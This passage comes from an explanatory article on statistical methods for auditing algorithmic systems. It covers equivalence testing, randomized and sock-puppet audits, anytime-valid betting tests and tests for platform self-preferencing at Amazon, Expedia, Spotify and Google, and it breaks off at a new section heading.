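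Suppose a hiring tool advances 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, an impact ratio of 0.9. A significance test rejects the hypothesis of equal rates, with a P value of about 0.025. The 90% interval for the ratio runs from 0.83 to 0.97, so the tool passes an equivalence test with a margin of 0.8, the rule of thumb that US agencies use for adverse impact. Both findings are correct, since the disparity is real but within the margin. If the tool had instead advanced 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the interval would run from 0.70 to 1.15, and neither test would reject its null hypothesis.

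Huang and Hooker therefore use three verdicts. A company passes if the interval lies entirely inside the margin and fails if it lies entirely outside. If it lies partly inside, the verdict is insufficient information, which does not count as a pass. All 34 Illinois insurers failed. After adjusting for an area's risk and whether it was in Chicago, Huang and Hooker found that premiums were $34 to $158 a year higher in zip codes where at least half the residents were non-white. They offer this as an illustration of the method, because the two adjustments leave out much of what insurers may legitimately consider.

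The choice of margin mattered for some insurers. For the one with the smallest gap, the interval ran from 7.7% to 10.5%, which is outside the 5% tolerance in a draft Colorado regulation but well inside the four-fifths band. Huang and Hooker required insurers to meet both, but a regulator using only the four-fifths band would have passed this insurer.

A test can include a tolerance without reversing the burden of proof. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) presume that the disparity lies between zero and the tolerance. For formally certifying a violation, they set the false positive rate for a system whose disparity equals the tolerance, because that is the compliant system most likely to trigger a false alarm. For early screening, they provide tests that accept more false alarms near the tolerance to miss fewer violations. A journalist choosing which of fifty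 platforms to investigate would probably want the screening test, while a regulator about to impose a fine would want certification.

The closer the true disparity is to the margin, the more data the audit needs. If the booking site had to prove that fees moved hotels in fewer than 5% of searches, and the true rate was 2%, it would pass only 40% of the time with 100 searches but 94% of the time with 400. For price gaps, Huang and Hooker start from a pilot sample of n₀ quotes and the standard error SE that it gives. At the 5% level and with 80% power, their formula comes to

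n = n₀ × SE² × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (margin − true gap)²

Suppose a pilot of 200 quotes gives a standard error of $4, and the margin is $18.51. An insurer whose true gap was $10 would need about 270 quotes to have an 80% chance of passing. If the true gap was $15, it would need about 1,600.

### Interventions and controls

Edelman's comma test is a paired design. The auditor sends two inputs that differ in one respect, so nothing they share can explain a difference in the output. Le Merrer and colleagues describe the same idea for a system that may be hiding discrimination behind a false explanation. The auditor submits one profile twice, changing only the race, and checks whether the decisions differ. Le Merrer and colleagues compare this to how groups test nightclubs' door policies.

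Pairs are harder to arrange when other people control the inputs. If hotels decide when to raise their fees, those that do may also have just renovated. An auditor can avoid this problem by choosing at random which hotels raise their fees. Suppose ten hotels agree to take part, the auditor picks five at random to pay higher fees, and exactly those five rise in the ranking. If fees had no effect, the same five would have risen whichever hotels the auditor had picked, and the probability of picking exactly those five is 1 in 252. This calculation requires no assumption about how the site ranks hotels, because the randomness comes from the auditor's selection.

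Feeds and ad systems respond to a user's history, so the auditor may have to supply the user as well. In a sock-puppet audit, a program runs accounts that behave according to a script. XRay, a tool that Le Merrer and colleagues discuss, used fake Gmail accounts containing different emails and tracked the ads that each account received. An ad that turns up mainly in accounts with a particular email was probably a response to that email. The auditor has to distribute the emails carefully, since the effects of two that always appear together are impossible to separate. (A platform may also recognize scripted accounts and treat them differently.)

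Before attributing a difference to the intervention, the auditor needs to know how much the output varies when nothing has changed. An identical-input control measures this by sending the same input more than once. A positive control checks that the test detects a change known to be there.

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that compares the toxicity of a model's responses with the toxicity of responses from an earlier, approved version. When the researchers compared three models with themselves, changing only the random seed, the test raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of runs. They then retrained each model to remove its safety training, producing ten altered versions of each. The test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time.

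Without a positive control, a finding of no effect may mean that the test couldn't have detected one. An outside auditor who can't retrain a booking site's ranker can still change something that should matter under every candidate objective, such as doubling a hotel's room price. If the hotel's position still doesn't change, the auditor may be looking at stored copies of old pages.

### Looking at the results along the way

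Auditors often look at results as they arrive, follow up suspicious ones and stop when they are convinced. Ordinary P values are not valid under these conditions. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who checks the P value after every observation and keeps collecting data indefinitely is certain to get a significant result eventually, even if the null hypothesis is true. Running many separate tests causes a similar problem. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false rejection is 64% if every null hypothesis is true.

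Anytime-valid tests keep the false positive rate at or below the chosen level no matter when the auditor stops. Zhou and colleagues, like Richter and colleagues, use a method called testing by betting. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, before each observation, bets against the null hypothesis at odds that would be fair if it were true. If the null hypothesis is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level as soon as the stake reaches 20.

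In the earlier example of random swaps, a site that ranks by relevance puts hotel B first in 10% of page loads. An auditor who suspects that the true figure is 50% multiplies the stake by 0.5/0.1 = 5 when B comes first and by 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 when it doesn't. If the site does rank by relevance, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.56 ≈ 1. If B comes first in the first and third loads but not the second, a stake of 1 grows to about 13.9. If B also comes first in the fourth, the stake rises to 69 and the auditor can stop. The auditor can choose each query based on all the earlier answers, as long as they place each bet before seeing the next answer.

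Zhou and colleagues apply this to searches for groups of inputs on which an AI system falls below a required standard. They test two null hypotheses side by side. The "model's null" is that every group above a minimum size (5% of inputs in their experiments) meets the standard. The "auditor's null" is that the search strategy will find a failing group within a set budget of queries, so rejecting it means that the system has passed this particular audit. They prove that no anytime-valid test of the auditor's null can have more power than its false positive rate before the budget runs out. An audit can therefore fail a system early, but it has to use its full query budget before it can meaningfully pass one.

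One test of the method used a simulated system that answered science questions and did badly in chemistry. An auditor who knew where the weakness lay could expose it with as few as 15 to 25 observations, but auditors with fixed sampling plans often missed it and passed the system. In another experiment, a language model extracted social information from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall but only 58% of the time in its worst category, and an adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. A pass shows that the whole system meets the standard only if the auditor's strategy would find a failing group whenever one exists. The same is true when an auditor looks for searches in which an engine favours its own services and finds none.

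Others can judge a result only if they know the null hypothesis, the margin, the power and all the queries, including those that found nothing. Huang and Hooker's protocol also has the auditor collect all quotes within a short period, in case the company updates its algorithm partway through, and record the time and model version with each price. If the auditor of the booking site saw the hotel move up in six of 100 searches, reporting only that the test found no violation would be misleading, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 13%. The true rate may be well below the 5% tolerance or more than double it.

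## How do researchers test whether a ranking serves relevance?

To find out whether a platform favours its own products, a practice known as self-preferencing, researchers usually have to compare those products with others on the same page, because they can't change who owns a product. An auditor can arrange for a hotel to pay a higher fee, for example, but can't turn an independent publisher's ebook into one of Amazon's own. A high rank alone is weak evidence of self-preferencing, because shoppers may like the platform's products.

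### A bonus in the ranking score

Reimers and Waldfogel (2024), in *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, make the suspicion precise with a model of how a platform ranks. Each product has an appeal δ, which measures how much shoppers want it at its current price, whatever its position on the page. The platform gives each product a score and puts the highest score first:

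score = κ₁ × ln(price) + κ₂ × δ + ψ × own

Here "own" is 1 for the products the platform may favour and 0 for the rest, κ₁ and κ₂ are the weights on price and appeal, and ψ is a bonus. Any non-zero ψ counts as bias, and a negative ψ is a bias against the platform's own products.

If κ₁ and the bonus ψ are both zero, the platform ranks by appeal alone, which is the best order for shoppers and the closest thing in the model to relevance. If κ₁ equals κ₂ and ψ is zero, the ranking comes very close to maximizing the sellers' total revenue. Reimers and Waldfogel treat both rankings, and every mixture in between, as unbiased, because no other order would help shoppers without reducing the sellers' revenue. Rejecting ψ = 0 therefore rejects relevance, revenue and every mixture of the two, but a ranking that passes the test may still serve revenue more than relevance.

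A platform could produce this bonus by maximizing its own income, without deciding to favour its own products. It would weight each product's expected revenue by the share it keeps. If it kept 30% of the price on its own products and 15% on the others, this weighting would add ln 2, or about 0.69, to the score of each of its own products (with κ₁ and κ₂ both at 1).

### Two ways to look for the bonus

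The conditioning-on-observables test compares the ranks of a platform's own products with those of other products, after adjusting for measured characteristics. The researcher fits an equation that predicts a product's rank from its ownership, price, reviews and other measured characteristics. If the platform's own products rank four positions higher than their characteristics other than ownership predict, the estimated bias is four positions. The estimate is correct only if the measured characteristics capture a product's appeal, or if whatever they miss is equally common in both groups. The usual version also treats ranks as evenly spaced, so moving from 2nd place to 1st counts the same as moving from 42nd to 41st.

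The outcome-based test compares how well the platform's own products perform with how well other products perform at the same rank. Products at the same rank have roughly the same score. If two products have the same score and price, but one score includes a bonus, that product's appeal, δ, must be lower by ψ/κ₂. It should therefore sell less, because in the model sales at a given rank are proportional to e^δ. With ψ/κ₂ at 0.69, the platform's own products would sell half as much as others at the same rank and price.

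An outcome-based test requires sales figures, which platforms rarely release, but the researcher doesn't need to know why shoppers like a product. The test also assumes that a better position raises sales in the same proportion for both groups. Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2024), in *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, add that the researcher must account for anything linked to ownership that affects sales other than through the ranking. For example, if a platform also promoted its own products in a newsletter, the extra sales could hide a bonus in the ranking.

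Reimers and Waldfogel compared the two tests on simulated rankings in which they had set the bonus themselves. Each simulation had 200 markets of 50 products, and the platform owned about 16% of the products. Sales depended on one characteristic that the researcher could measure, another that only the platform could see, and chance. The conditioning-on-observables test correctly identified the direction of the bias, or its absence, in 78% of cases, and the outcome-based test did so in 98%. When there was no bias, the conditioning-on-observables test was right only 13% of the time.

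Its weakness is clear in two of the simulated settings. In one, the platform gave its own products a large bonus, and they were no better than others in the hidden characteristic. In the other, it gave no bonus, but its products tended to be much better in the hidden characteristic. The average rank of the platform's products was 14 in both.

The percentages partly reflect which cases Reimers and Waldfogel chose to simulate. They tried seven values for the correlation between ownership and hidden quality, only one of which was zero. A test that was right 95% of the time at that value and never at the other six would score about 13.6% overall, so the 13% figure isn't an estimate of how often the test fails on real platforms. When the researcher could measure the hidden characteristic too, the test correctly found no bias 93% of the time. The simulation also met all the requirements of the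 outcome-based test, including accurate sales figures.

### Ebooks, hotels and songs

Reimers and Waldfogel then applied both tests to data from three platforms. The table gives the bias in rank positions.

| Platform | Group tested | Conditioning-on-observables test | Outcome-based test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Kindle Daily Deal | Ebooks published by Amazon | 5.2 in favour | 42.9 in favour |
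| Expedia | Chain hotels | About 0.6 against | About 1.8 against |
| Spotify New Music Friday | Songs from major labels | 1.2 in favour | 4.2 against |

The Kindle page promotes about 50 ebooks a day. Over 76 days in 2022, Amazon's own titles had an average position of 17.5, against 26.5 for the others, although they sold fewer than half as many copies. They also sold about 50% less than other ebooks at the same rank and price. Both tests therefore point to a bias in Amazon's favour, but their estimates of its size differ greatly.

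The evidence that the ranking favours Amazon's ebooks is much better than the evidence for the size of the bias. The figure of 42.9 positions is hard to take literally, because adding it to the ebooks' average rank of 17.5 gives about 60, on a page with 50 places. Reimers and Waldfogel first derive the same number as a ratio, meaning that Amazon's ebooks would have ranks 42.9 times worse without the bias. When they estimate their full model and remove the bonus, the ebooks' average rank worsens by 23.6 positions, from 17.5 to 41.1.

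Even the direction depends on sales figures that a data company inferred from Amazon's sales rankings. Reimers and Waldfogel warn that these figures may not distinguish purchases from loans through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, which includes nearly all of Amazon's own titles but only some of the others. If the figures miss loans, Amazon's ebooks are more popular than they appear, and part of the 50% gap isn't bias. Reimers and Waldfogel present all their estimates more as illustrations of the method than as findings about the platforms.

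The Kindle data also conflict with pure relevance in a way unrelated to ownership. At the same rank, expensive ebooks sold less than cheap ones. Appeal already takes the price into account, so a ranking by appeal alone would leave no such gap. One would expect the gap if Amazon put some weight on revenue, which Reimers and Waldfogel don't count as bias.

Expedia doesn't own hotels, so Reimers and Waldfogel tested whether its ranking was biased for or against chains. The data cover 399,342 searches from 2013, and in 121,545 of them Expedia had put the hotels in random order. The random order let them measure directly how much a hotel's position affects its bookings. At the same rank, shoppers were 0.8 percentage points more likely to book a chain hotel, which suggests that Expedia ranked chains slightly too low. In the full model, the estimated bias is 0.8 positions.

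On Spotify, the tests give opposite results. Spotify was suspected of favouring the major record labels because they owned stakes in the company. In 2017 playlists from 26 countries, songs from major labels ranked 1.2 positions higher than their measured characteristics predicted, which suggests bias in their favour. But they also drew over 40% more streams than independent songs at the same rank, which suggests they were ranked too low. Reimers and Waldfogel had no streaming figures for songs outside a country's top 200, so they filled in the lowest number they had observed. One explanation for the conflicting results is that major-label songs had some appeal the researchers couldn't measure, such as the artist's publicity, and Spotify's curators allowed for only part of it.

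Curators who ignored the label could also produce a gap in streams. Their guesses about new songs are uncertain, and 43% of the major-label songs in the data reached a country's top 200, compared with 24% of the independent ones. If a curator thinks a major-label song and an independent song are equally promising, the major-label song will probably do better. The outcome-based test would then indicate a bias against major labels, even though the label had not affected the ranking.

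### Average and marginal cases

The outcome-based test has the same logic as an older test of police searches, which Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001) used in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* to study car searches by Maryland state police. Officers who only wanted to find contraband would search the drivers most likely to be carrying it. Prejudiced officers would also search members of a disliked group on weaker suspicion, so their searches of that group would find contraband less often. About a third of searches found contraband for both Black and white drivers, and a much smaller share did for Hispanic drivers. Knowles and his colleagues found no sign of prejudice against Black drivers relative to white drivers, but concluded that there might be prejudice against Hispanic drivers.

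Success rates can mislead because they average over everyone officers search, while prejudice affects the marginal case, the least suspicious driver they still choose to search. Suppose officers search any driver who is at least 20% likely to be carrying contraband, regardless of group. If the searched drivers in one group are all 25% likely to be carrying it and those in another are all 60% likely, the success rates will differ widely without any prejudice. Success rates can also be equal despite prejudice. Suppose officers apply a double standard, searching drivers in one group who are at least 20% likely to be carrying contraband, but only those who are at least 40% likely in the other. If half the searched drivers in the first group are at 20% and half at 60%, while all those in the second are at 40%, both success rates will be 40%.

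Knowles, Persico and Todd dealt with this by assuming that drivers respond to the police. If one type of driver were likelier to carry contraband, officers would search that type more, and those drivers would carry less, until every driver the police searched was equally likely to be carrying. Average and marginal cases would then be the same. The assumption requires drivers to know fairly well how often police search people like them.

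The problem affects long rankings less. A product in seventh place scored below the one in sixth and above the one in eighth, so its score lies in a narrow range. The score of the product in first place, however, has no upper limit. In this invented example, a booking site adds a bonus of 1 to the expected bookings of its own hotels.

| Search | Own hotel's bookings per 100 viewers if first | Rival's bookings per 100 viewers if first | First place with the bonus |
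|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 | Own hotel |
| 2 | 5 | 5.5 | Own hotel |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | Rival |

The site's own hotels and the rival both average 7 bookings per 100 viewers when they come first. An outcome-based test limited to first place would therefore show no difference, even though the bonus decided the order in search 2. Researchers can miss a bonus in the same way if they compare broad bands, such as the top ten, or compare products that appeared on a page without looking at their positions.

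### Amazon's search results

For *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (2023), Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay used a browser extension to record what 184 frequent Amazon shoppers saw in 3,019 searches. Within the same search, Amazon's brands ranked 6.2 positions higher than other products. The gap was 3.8 positions after adjusting for price, reviews, delivery speed, how well the product's title matched the search term, and other visible features. This is nearly 60% of the advantage of a sponsored listing. The researchers couldn't see how often shoppers clicked on or bought each product, and they accept that this information might justify the higher positions.

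In a later experiment, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025), in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, tried to estimate this unmeasured appeal. The extension hid Amazon's brands from one randomly chosen group of shoppers and a random set of products from another, and the remaining products slid up the page. Some products therefore changed position for reasons unrelated to their quality, which allowed the researchers to separate the effect of position from the appeal of the product. About half of the association between rank and shoppers' choices reflected unmeasured quality. Amazon's brands ranked about six positions higher than products with the same visible features, and about five positions higher after the researchers also adjusted for the estimated unmeasured appeal. (Fradkin joined Amazon in August 2025, after they had completed the analysis.)

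In the researchers' model of demand, moving Amazon's brands down by five positions would make shoppers about 0.26% worse off, because some of them strongly prefer those brands. Ranking by average appeal is always best for shoppers in Reimers and Waldfogel's basic model, but not necessarily when tastes differ. The five-position advantage is therefore evidence against the candidate "ranks by average appeal", but much weaker evidence against "ranks for the benefit of shoppers".

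Jürgensmeier and Skiera reached a different result with a conditioning-on-observables test in five steps:

1. Measure how strongly the platform recommends each offer.
2. Identify and measure the attributes that could influence the recommendation.
3. Define self-preferencing for the case at hand.
4. Separate the attributes that may influence the recommendation from the protected ones, such as ownership, that may not.
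5. Estimate how the recommendation depends on all of them, and test whether the effect of the protected attribute is zero.

The researchers measured how much Amazon recommended an offer by the offer's visibility, which is roughly its share of the expected clicks across a million search terms. To avoid missing an important attribute, they compared their data with the ranking factors that EU law requires Amazon to disclose, and asked 300 British shoppers what influenced their choices. The data cover Amazon's German, French and British sites from May 2020 to January 2021.

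Their first study followed products whose default seller alternated between Amazon and other sellers. It compared the same product on different days, so lasting differences in product quality couldn't affect the result. In seven of eight samples, products were not significantly more or less visible when Amazon was the default seller. In the eighth, French bestsellers were 4.9% more visible, but eight independent tests at the 5% level have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one false positive.

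The tests differed greatly in power. For bestsellers in all three countries combined, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% less visible to 8% more visible, which makes a large bias unlikely. For batteries, it runs from about 11% less visible to 73% more visible, so that test could easily have missed a large bias.

The second study compared Amazon Basics, one of Amazon's own brands, with similar products from independent sellers' own labels. After adjustment, Amazon Basics products were 46% to 50% less visible, the opposite of what Farronato and her co-authors found. The two teams studied different countries and years and measured prominence differently, but the choice of controls may matter as much. Jürgensmeier and Skiera adjusted for sales rank, which the American study didn't have. Sales are good evidence of what shoppers want, but they also depend on how visible a product was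 in the past. If Amazon had favoured its brands earlier, those brands would have gained extra sales and reviews, and adjusting for these would mean counting the results of favouritism as merit.

Farronato and colleagues raise the same concern about reviews. In Jürgensmeier and Skiera's data, Amazon Basics products had 4.5 times as many reviews as their competitors. Jürgensmeier and Skiera also ran an outcome-based test as a cross-check. For Amazon Basics, they found no significant bias in two of the countries and a bias against the brand in the third.

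Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon self-preferencing in the face of heightened antitrust scrutiny*, avoided the problem of product appeal that researchers can't measure by looking at changes over time. Amazon said in a report to the EU that its primary goal in ranking search results was "to feature the items customers want to purchase". Shoppers' tastes usually change slowly, so a ranking that pursued this goal consistently shouldn't suddenly change its treatment of one company's brands.

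Waldfogel ran 100 searches a week on 22 Amazon sites from June 2023 to March 2024. In October 2023, the ranking advantage of Amazon's brands shrank by about ten positions, while other major brands kept theirs. This happened a month after the EU designated Amazon a "gatekeeper", its term for the largest platforms, and shortly after the US government sued the company. About a quarter of the change came from the same products appearing lower in the results, and the rest from Amazon showing different products of its own.

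The rankings before and after October can't both have maximized the same measure of relevance unless shoppers suddenly lost interest in Amazon's brands that month. We can't tell from this change which ranking was closer to maximizing it, because Amazon may have removed a bonus or introduced a penalty. Comparing the positions of Amazon's brands with those of other products would require good controls for the products' appeal. *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, an earlier version of the study, used only rudimentary controls to estimate that Amazon's brands had an average advantage of 24 positions.

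### What makes two products similar?

The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids gatekeepers to rank their own products more favourably than "similar" products from other companies. Products are similar in a conditioning-on-observables test if they have the same measured characteristics, and in an outcome-based test if they would sell equally well in the same position. In *The Self-Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision*, Haupt proposes a definition based on counterfactual fairness, which requires a decision about a person to be the same as it would have been if a sensitive attribute, such as the person's sex, had been different.

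Applied strictly to rankings, the standard would require a product to keep its position if another company owned it. Haupt allows ownership to affect the ranking only by changing the predicted number of clicks or purchases. If shoppers buy more from Amazon because they trust its deliveries, Amazon may take this into account. But if two offers have the same predicted success in every position and face the same competitors, ownership must not affect where the platform puts them. The predictions must be calibrated, meaning that they match the average outcome that would follow if the platform put the offer in a given position.

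Haupt is more cautious than Reimers and Waldfogel about gaps in outcomes. In one of his examples, 12% of shoppers click on the platform's own offers in a prominent position, and 10% click on comparable offers from other sellers in that position. The difference doesn't establish bias, because the platform's offers may be better in ways the data don't capture. Haupt would have the platform assign the position at random among offers with the same predicted success, and check whether ownership still made a difference.

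The full protocol requires the platform's cooperation. The platform would first check how strongly each ranking factor reveals ownership. It could use a revealing factor, such as "shipped by Amazon", to predict purchases, but not to rank offers directly. It would then randomize the ranking for a small share of traffic, perhaps one request in 10,000, to learn how position affects clicks and purchases. Finally, it would test whether its declared ranking rule fits the rankings users saw. Because the platform passes if this test does not reject the rule, a regulator would also need to know the test's power.

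## When a "maximizes relevance" hypothesis fails, what has been refuted?

Suppose hotel B jumps to the top of the invented booking site after its fee goes up, contrary to what the auditor predicted for a site that ranks by relevance. The prediction also depended on auxiliary assumptions, for example that the site wasn't running an experiment on this visitor. The jump shows that the hypothesized objective or at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but not which.

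Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment in physics never tests a single hypothesis, only a whole group of them. The philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument to knowledge in general in 1951. If O is the objective, A₁ to Aₙ are the auxiliary assumptions and P is the prediction, the logic is:

- If O, A₁, A₂, … and Aₙ are all true, then P is true.
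- P is false.
- Therefore at least one of O, A₁, A₂, … and Aₙ is false.

The auditor can conclude that O is false only if all the auxiliary assumptions are true.

Astronomers have met this problem twice with Newton's theory of gravity. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the orbit the theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to the position he had calculated. When Mercury strayed too, Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, but nobody found it. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's general relativity replaced it.

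### The assumptions in a relevance audit

An audit of a ranking depends on at least seven auxiliary assumptions. When a prediction fails, the operator can blame any of them, and may be right.

| Auxiliary assumption | Possible defence by the operator | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor's measure of relevance matches the system's | The site aims for satisfaction, but the auditor counted clicks | See whether other measures, such as time on the page or blind ratings, give the same result |
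| The auditor is looking at the right users and period | The ranking loses clicks today but brings people back next month | Fix the group and period in advance, and follow the same users for longer |
| The test accounts resemble real users | Empty accounts get default results that few customers see | Compare their pages with those that volunteers' browsers record |
| The auditor knows the stock, legal and spam constraints | The missing item had sold out, or the site had no right to show it | Test only items that were certainly available and permitted |
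| The system optimizes well | The site aims for relevance but guessed badly | See whether its mistakes favour the operator more often than rivals |
| Exploration, caching and live experiments don't explain the result | The auditor saw a random trial or a stored copy of an old page | Repeat identical queries at different times and from different accounts |
| One component made the choice | The ranker is neutral, but a separate filter or box moved the item | Test the components separately, or make the claim about the whole page |

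Some of these checks conflict. In their Amazon study, Jürgensmeier and Skiera relied on about a million searches a day from anonymous browsing sessions, because Amazon would have blocked logged-in accounts that searched so much. They acknowledge that they can't tell from these results whether Amazon favours itself in personalized results. Recording volunteers' pages would solve that problem but capture far fewer searches.

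The defence that the system guessed badly can be checked statistically. If a booking site's mistakes had nothing to do with ownership, they should favour its own hotels about as often as comparable rivals. Suppose an auditor finds 20 searches in which the site ranked one of its own hotels and a comparable rival in the wrong order, and its own hotel came first in 17 of them. If each mistake was equally likely to favour either hotel, the probability of 17 or more is about 0.1%. This makes it very unlikely that the mistakes were unrelated to ownership, but there could still be an innocent explanation. For example, the site may have more data on its own hotels and overrate them as a result.

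Product quality that the auditor can't measure violates the first assumption in the table, and it produced misleading results in one of the two tests in Reimers and Waldfogel's simulations. The seller's unknown costs cause a similar problem in audits of pricing algorithms.

### How far belief in the objective should fall

Bayes' theorem shows how much a failed prediction should lower an auditor's confidence in the objective and in the auxiliary assumptions. In this invented example, the auditor starts out 70% confident that the site maximizes relevance and 60% confident that all the auxiliary assumptions hold, treats the two as independent, and then sees the prediction fail. The probability of that failure is 0.05 if the objective and the assumptions hold, 0.80 if only the assumptions hold, and 0.50 if any assumption is false, since the test then provides no information about the objective.

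| What is true | Probability before the test | Probability of a failed prediction | Probability after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective and auxiliaries | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Auxiliaries only | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Objective only | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Neither | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

Belief in the objective falls from 0.70 to 0.44, the sum (before rounding) of the two rows in which the objective holds. Belief in the auxiliary assumptions falls from 0.60 to 0.45. Both are now near 0.5, so the auditor is still close to undecided.

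If the auditor had checked the assumptions beforehand and become 95% confident in them, the same failed prediction would reduce belief in the objective to 0.18. The drop is larger only because the auditor tested the assumptions, for example by checking stock levels and repeating identical queries.

Seven independent assumptions that are each 93% likely have only a 60% chance of all being true. To be 95% confident in all seven, the auditor would need to be more than 99% confident in each. Running a second test that relies on entirely different assumptions may take less work. If that test also fails, and the auditor is only 60% confident in each test's assumptions, belief in the objective falls to 0.21. Repeating the original test helps less, because the same mistake can recur.

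People who start with different beliefs can also reasonably disagree about whether the objective or the auditor's assumptions are wrong. An engineer at the company who was 95% sure of the objective and 60% sure of the assumptions would, after the failure, still be 87% sure of the objective but only 21% sure of the assumptions.

### Google's links to its own services

Benjamin Edelman, who devised the comma test, and Benjamin Lockwood published a broader test of Google's results in January 2011. In August 2010 they had entered 32 search terms for services that search engines themselves offer, such as "email" and "maps", into Google, Yahoo, Bing, Ask and AOL. They reasoned that a search engine that ranks by relevance alone should link to its own services about as often as its competitors link to them. Google put one of its own services first for 11 of the 32 terms, about twice as often as Yahoo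 and Bing put a Google service first. The odds ratio, which would be 1 if there were no difference, was 3.1 for the first result (P = 0.02). For the whole first page it was 1.3, which was not statistically significant.

The reasoning assumes that search engines with the same objective produce similar rankings. Joshua Wright, a law professor at George Mason University, rejected this assumption in a series of blog posts. In *Investigating Search Bias*, Wright (2011) pointed out that search engines use different algorithms and that Google's users probably like Google's services more than other people do. If so, Google and Yahoo could each put its own email service first while maximizing relevance to its own users. Wright also objected that Edelman and Lockwood had picked search terms likely to produce links to Google, so their results couldn't show how common such links were overall.

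Edelman and Lockwood had anticipated the point about users' preferences and looked at clicks. On average, the first result received 72% of clicks. But when people searched Google for "email", Gmail, the first result, got 29% and Yahoo Mail, the second, got 54%. This is better evidence than the comparison between search engines, because the same users saw both links on the same page. However, "email" was the only term for which Edelman and Lockwood found a large and stable reversal at Google.

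The journalist Danny Sullivan, in Search Engine Land's *Study*, suggested other explanations. People may have clicked on Yahoo by mistake and come straight back, though Edelman told him the data didn't show this. Some may also have been looking for Gmail and found another way to reach it. Even if nobody clicked on Gmail by mistake, nearly half the people who clicked on Yahoo (25 of its 54 percentage points) would have to have done so by mistake to explain the gap.

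Sullivan and Edelman also disagreed about which part of the page Marissa Mayer of Google meant in 2007 when she spoke of putting Google's link first. Edelman and Lockwood had thought she meant the ordinary results. Sullivan watched the recording and concluded that she meant a row of finance links inside a special box. When he ran a finance search, Yahoo Finance appeared above Google Finance in the ordinary results. Edelman replied that Mayer had said the same about Google Maps, and that map boxes didn't link to competing services.

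The choice of component could change which company looked worse. Bing had no Microsoft links among its top three ordinary results for any of the 32 terms. In Appendix 4 to their study, Edelman and Lockwood also counted the special boxes that search engines place among the ordinary results. The odds ratio for self-links in the top three was then 14.7 for Bing and 1.8 for Google, mainly because Bing showed maps for terms such as "photos" and "translate".

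### Wright's new measurements

In *Extending & Rebutting Edelman & Lockwood on Search Bias*, Wright (2011) repeated the 32 searches in June and July 2011. He added the small search engine Blekko as a control because it had no reason to favour Google or Microsoft. He then ran 1,000 random queries from search records that AOL had released in 2006. The table shows how often Google or Bing alone put its own content first. The top row is Sullivan's count from the original data, which treats Google as alone if Bing disagreed.

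| Searches | Google alone put Google content first | Bing alone put Microsoft content first |
|---|---|---|
| 32 chosen terms, 2010 | 19% | 0% |
| 32 chosen terms, 2011 | 22% | 16% |
| 1,000 random queries, 2011 | 6.7% | 14.3% |

Wright concluded that Bing was consistently more biased than Google. For the top result, this is true only in the random sample. For the 32 terms, his conclusion depends on the whole first page, where he reports that Google linked to its own content when no rival did in 7.9% of queries, and Bing in 13.2%. These figures seem to be shares of results rather than of queries, because Google put its own content first in 44% of the queries.

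The low figure of 6.7% is also easy to misread, because most random queries have nothing to do with any Google service and so give Google no opportunity to favour itself. For the same sample, *How Much Search Bias Is There?* (Wright, 2011) reports that Google content was about 16 times more likely to appear on Google's first page than on a competitor's, and Microsoft content about 25 times more likely to appear on Bing's.

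Wright interpreted agreement between search engines differently in the two samples. In the 32-term replication, at least one competitor agreed more than 70% of the time when Google placed its own content in the top three, and Wright took this as a sign that the content was relevant. In the random sample, a competitor agreed only about 5% of the time when Google placed its own content in the top five. Wright then argued that because Bing did the same, the practice was probably ordinary product differentiation. Either interpretation could be correct, but together they leave very few results that could count against Google. One would be Google favouring itself while Bing didn't, which is roughly what Edelman and Lockwood had found in the ordinary results of 2010.

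Edelman, in *Revisiting Search Bias at Google*, replied that there was no natural baseline for comparing Google's results. If Google had half the market and five competitors had a tenth each, researchers could compare its results with the consensus among the others. But the next competitors after Bing and Yahoo were companies like Blekko, with far less than 1% of the market. He defended his use of short, common search terms by arguing that bias there affects more people, and said that AOL's records overrepresent odd queries.

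The two sides also meant different things by bias. *Defining and Measuring Search Bias*, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) white paper containing Wright's study, counts it as bias when a search engine ranks its own content more prominently than competing engines rank it. Such differences between search engines can help or harm users. Edelman and Lockwood wanted to infer from them that Google was not ranking by relevance, but the comparison alone can't support that inference.

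### Who paid for the research

Both sides had financial ties to companies with a stake in the dispute. Edelman said he wrote on his own initiative, not for the Google competitors he advised. In a statement to Sullivan, Google called Edelman a longtime paid consultant for Microsoft who had built a test that Google would fail.

Google had helped fund Wright's earlier academic research, according to The Intercept's *From Google Payroll to Government and Back Again* (2016). It also gave George Mason University $762,000 between 2011 and 2013. Wright joined the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2013, after agreeing to stay out of Google cases for a time, and later went to work for Google's main outside law firm. The Tech Transparency Project's *FTC Tech Hearings Stacked With Google-funded Speakers* describes ICLE as Google-funded. (The project is itself an advocacy group.)

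The numbers can be correct despite these ties, but each side chose its own search terms, comparison engines and definition of agreement, and those choices largely determined the results.

### An experiment on local results

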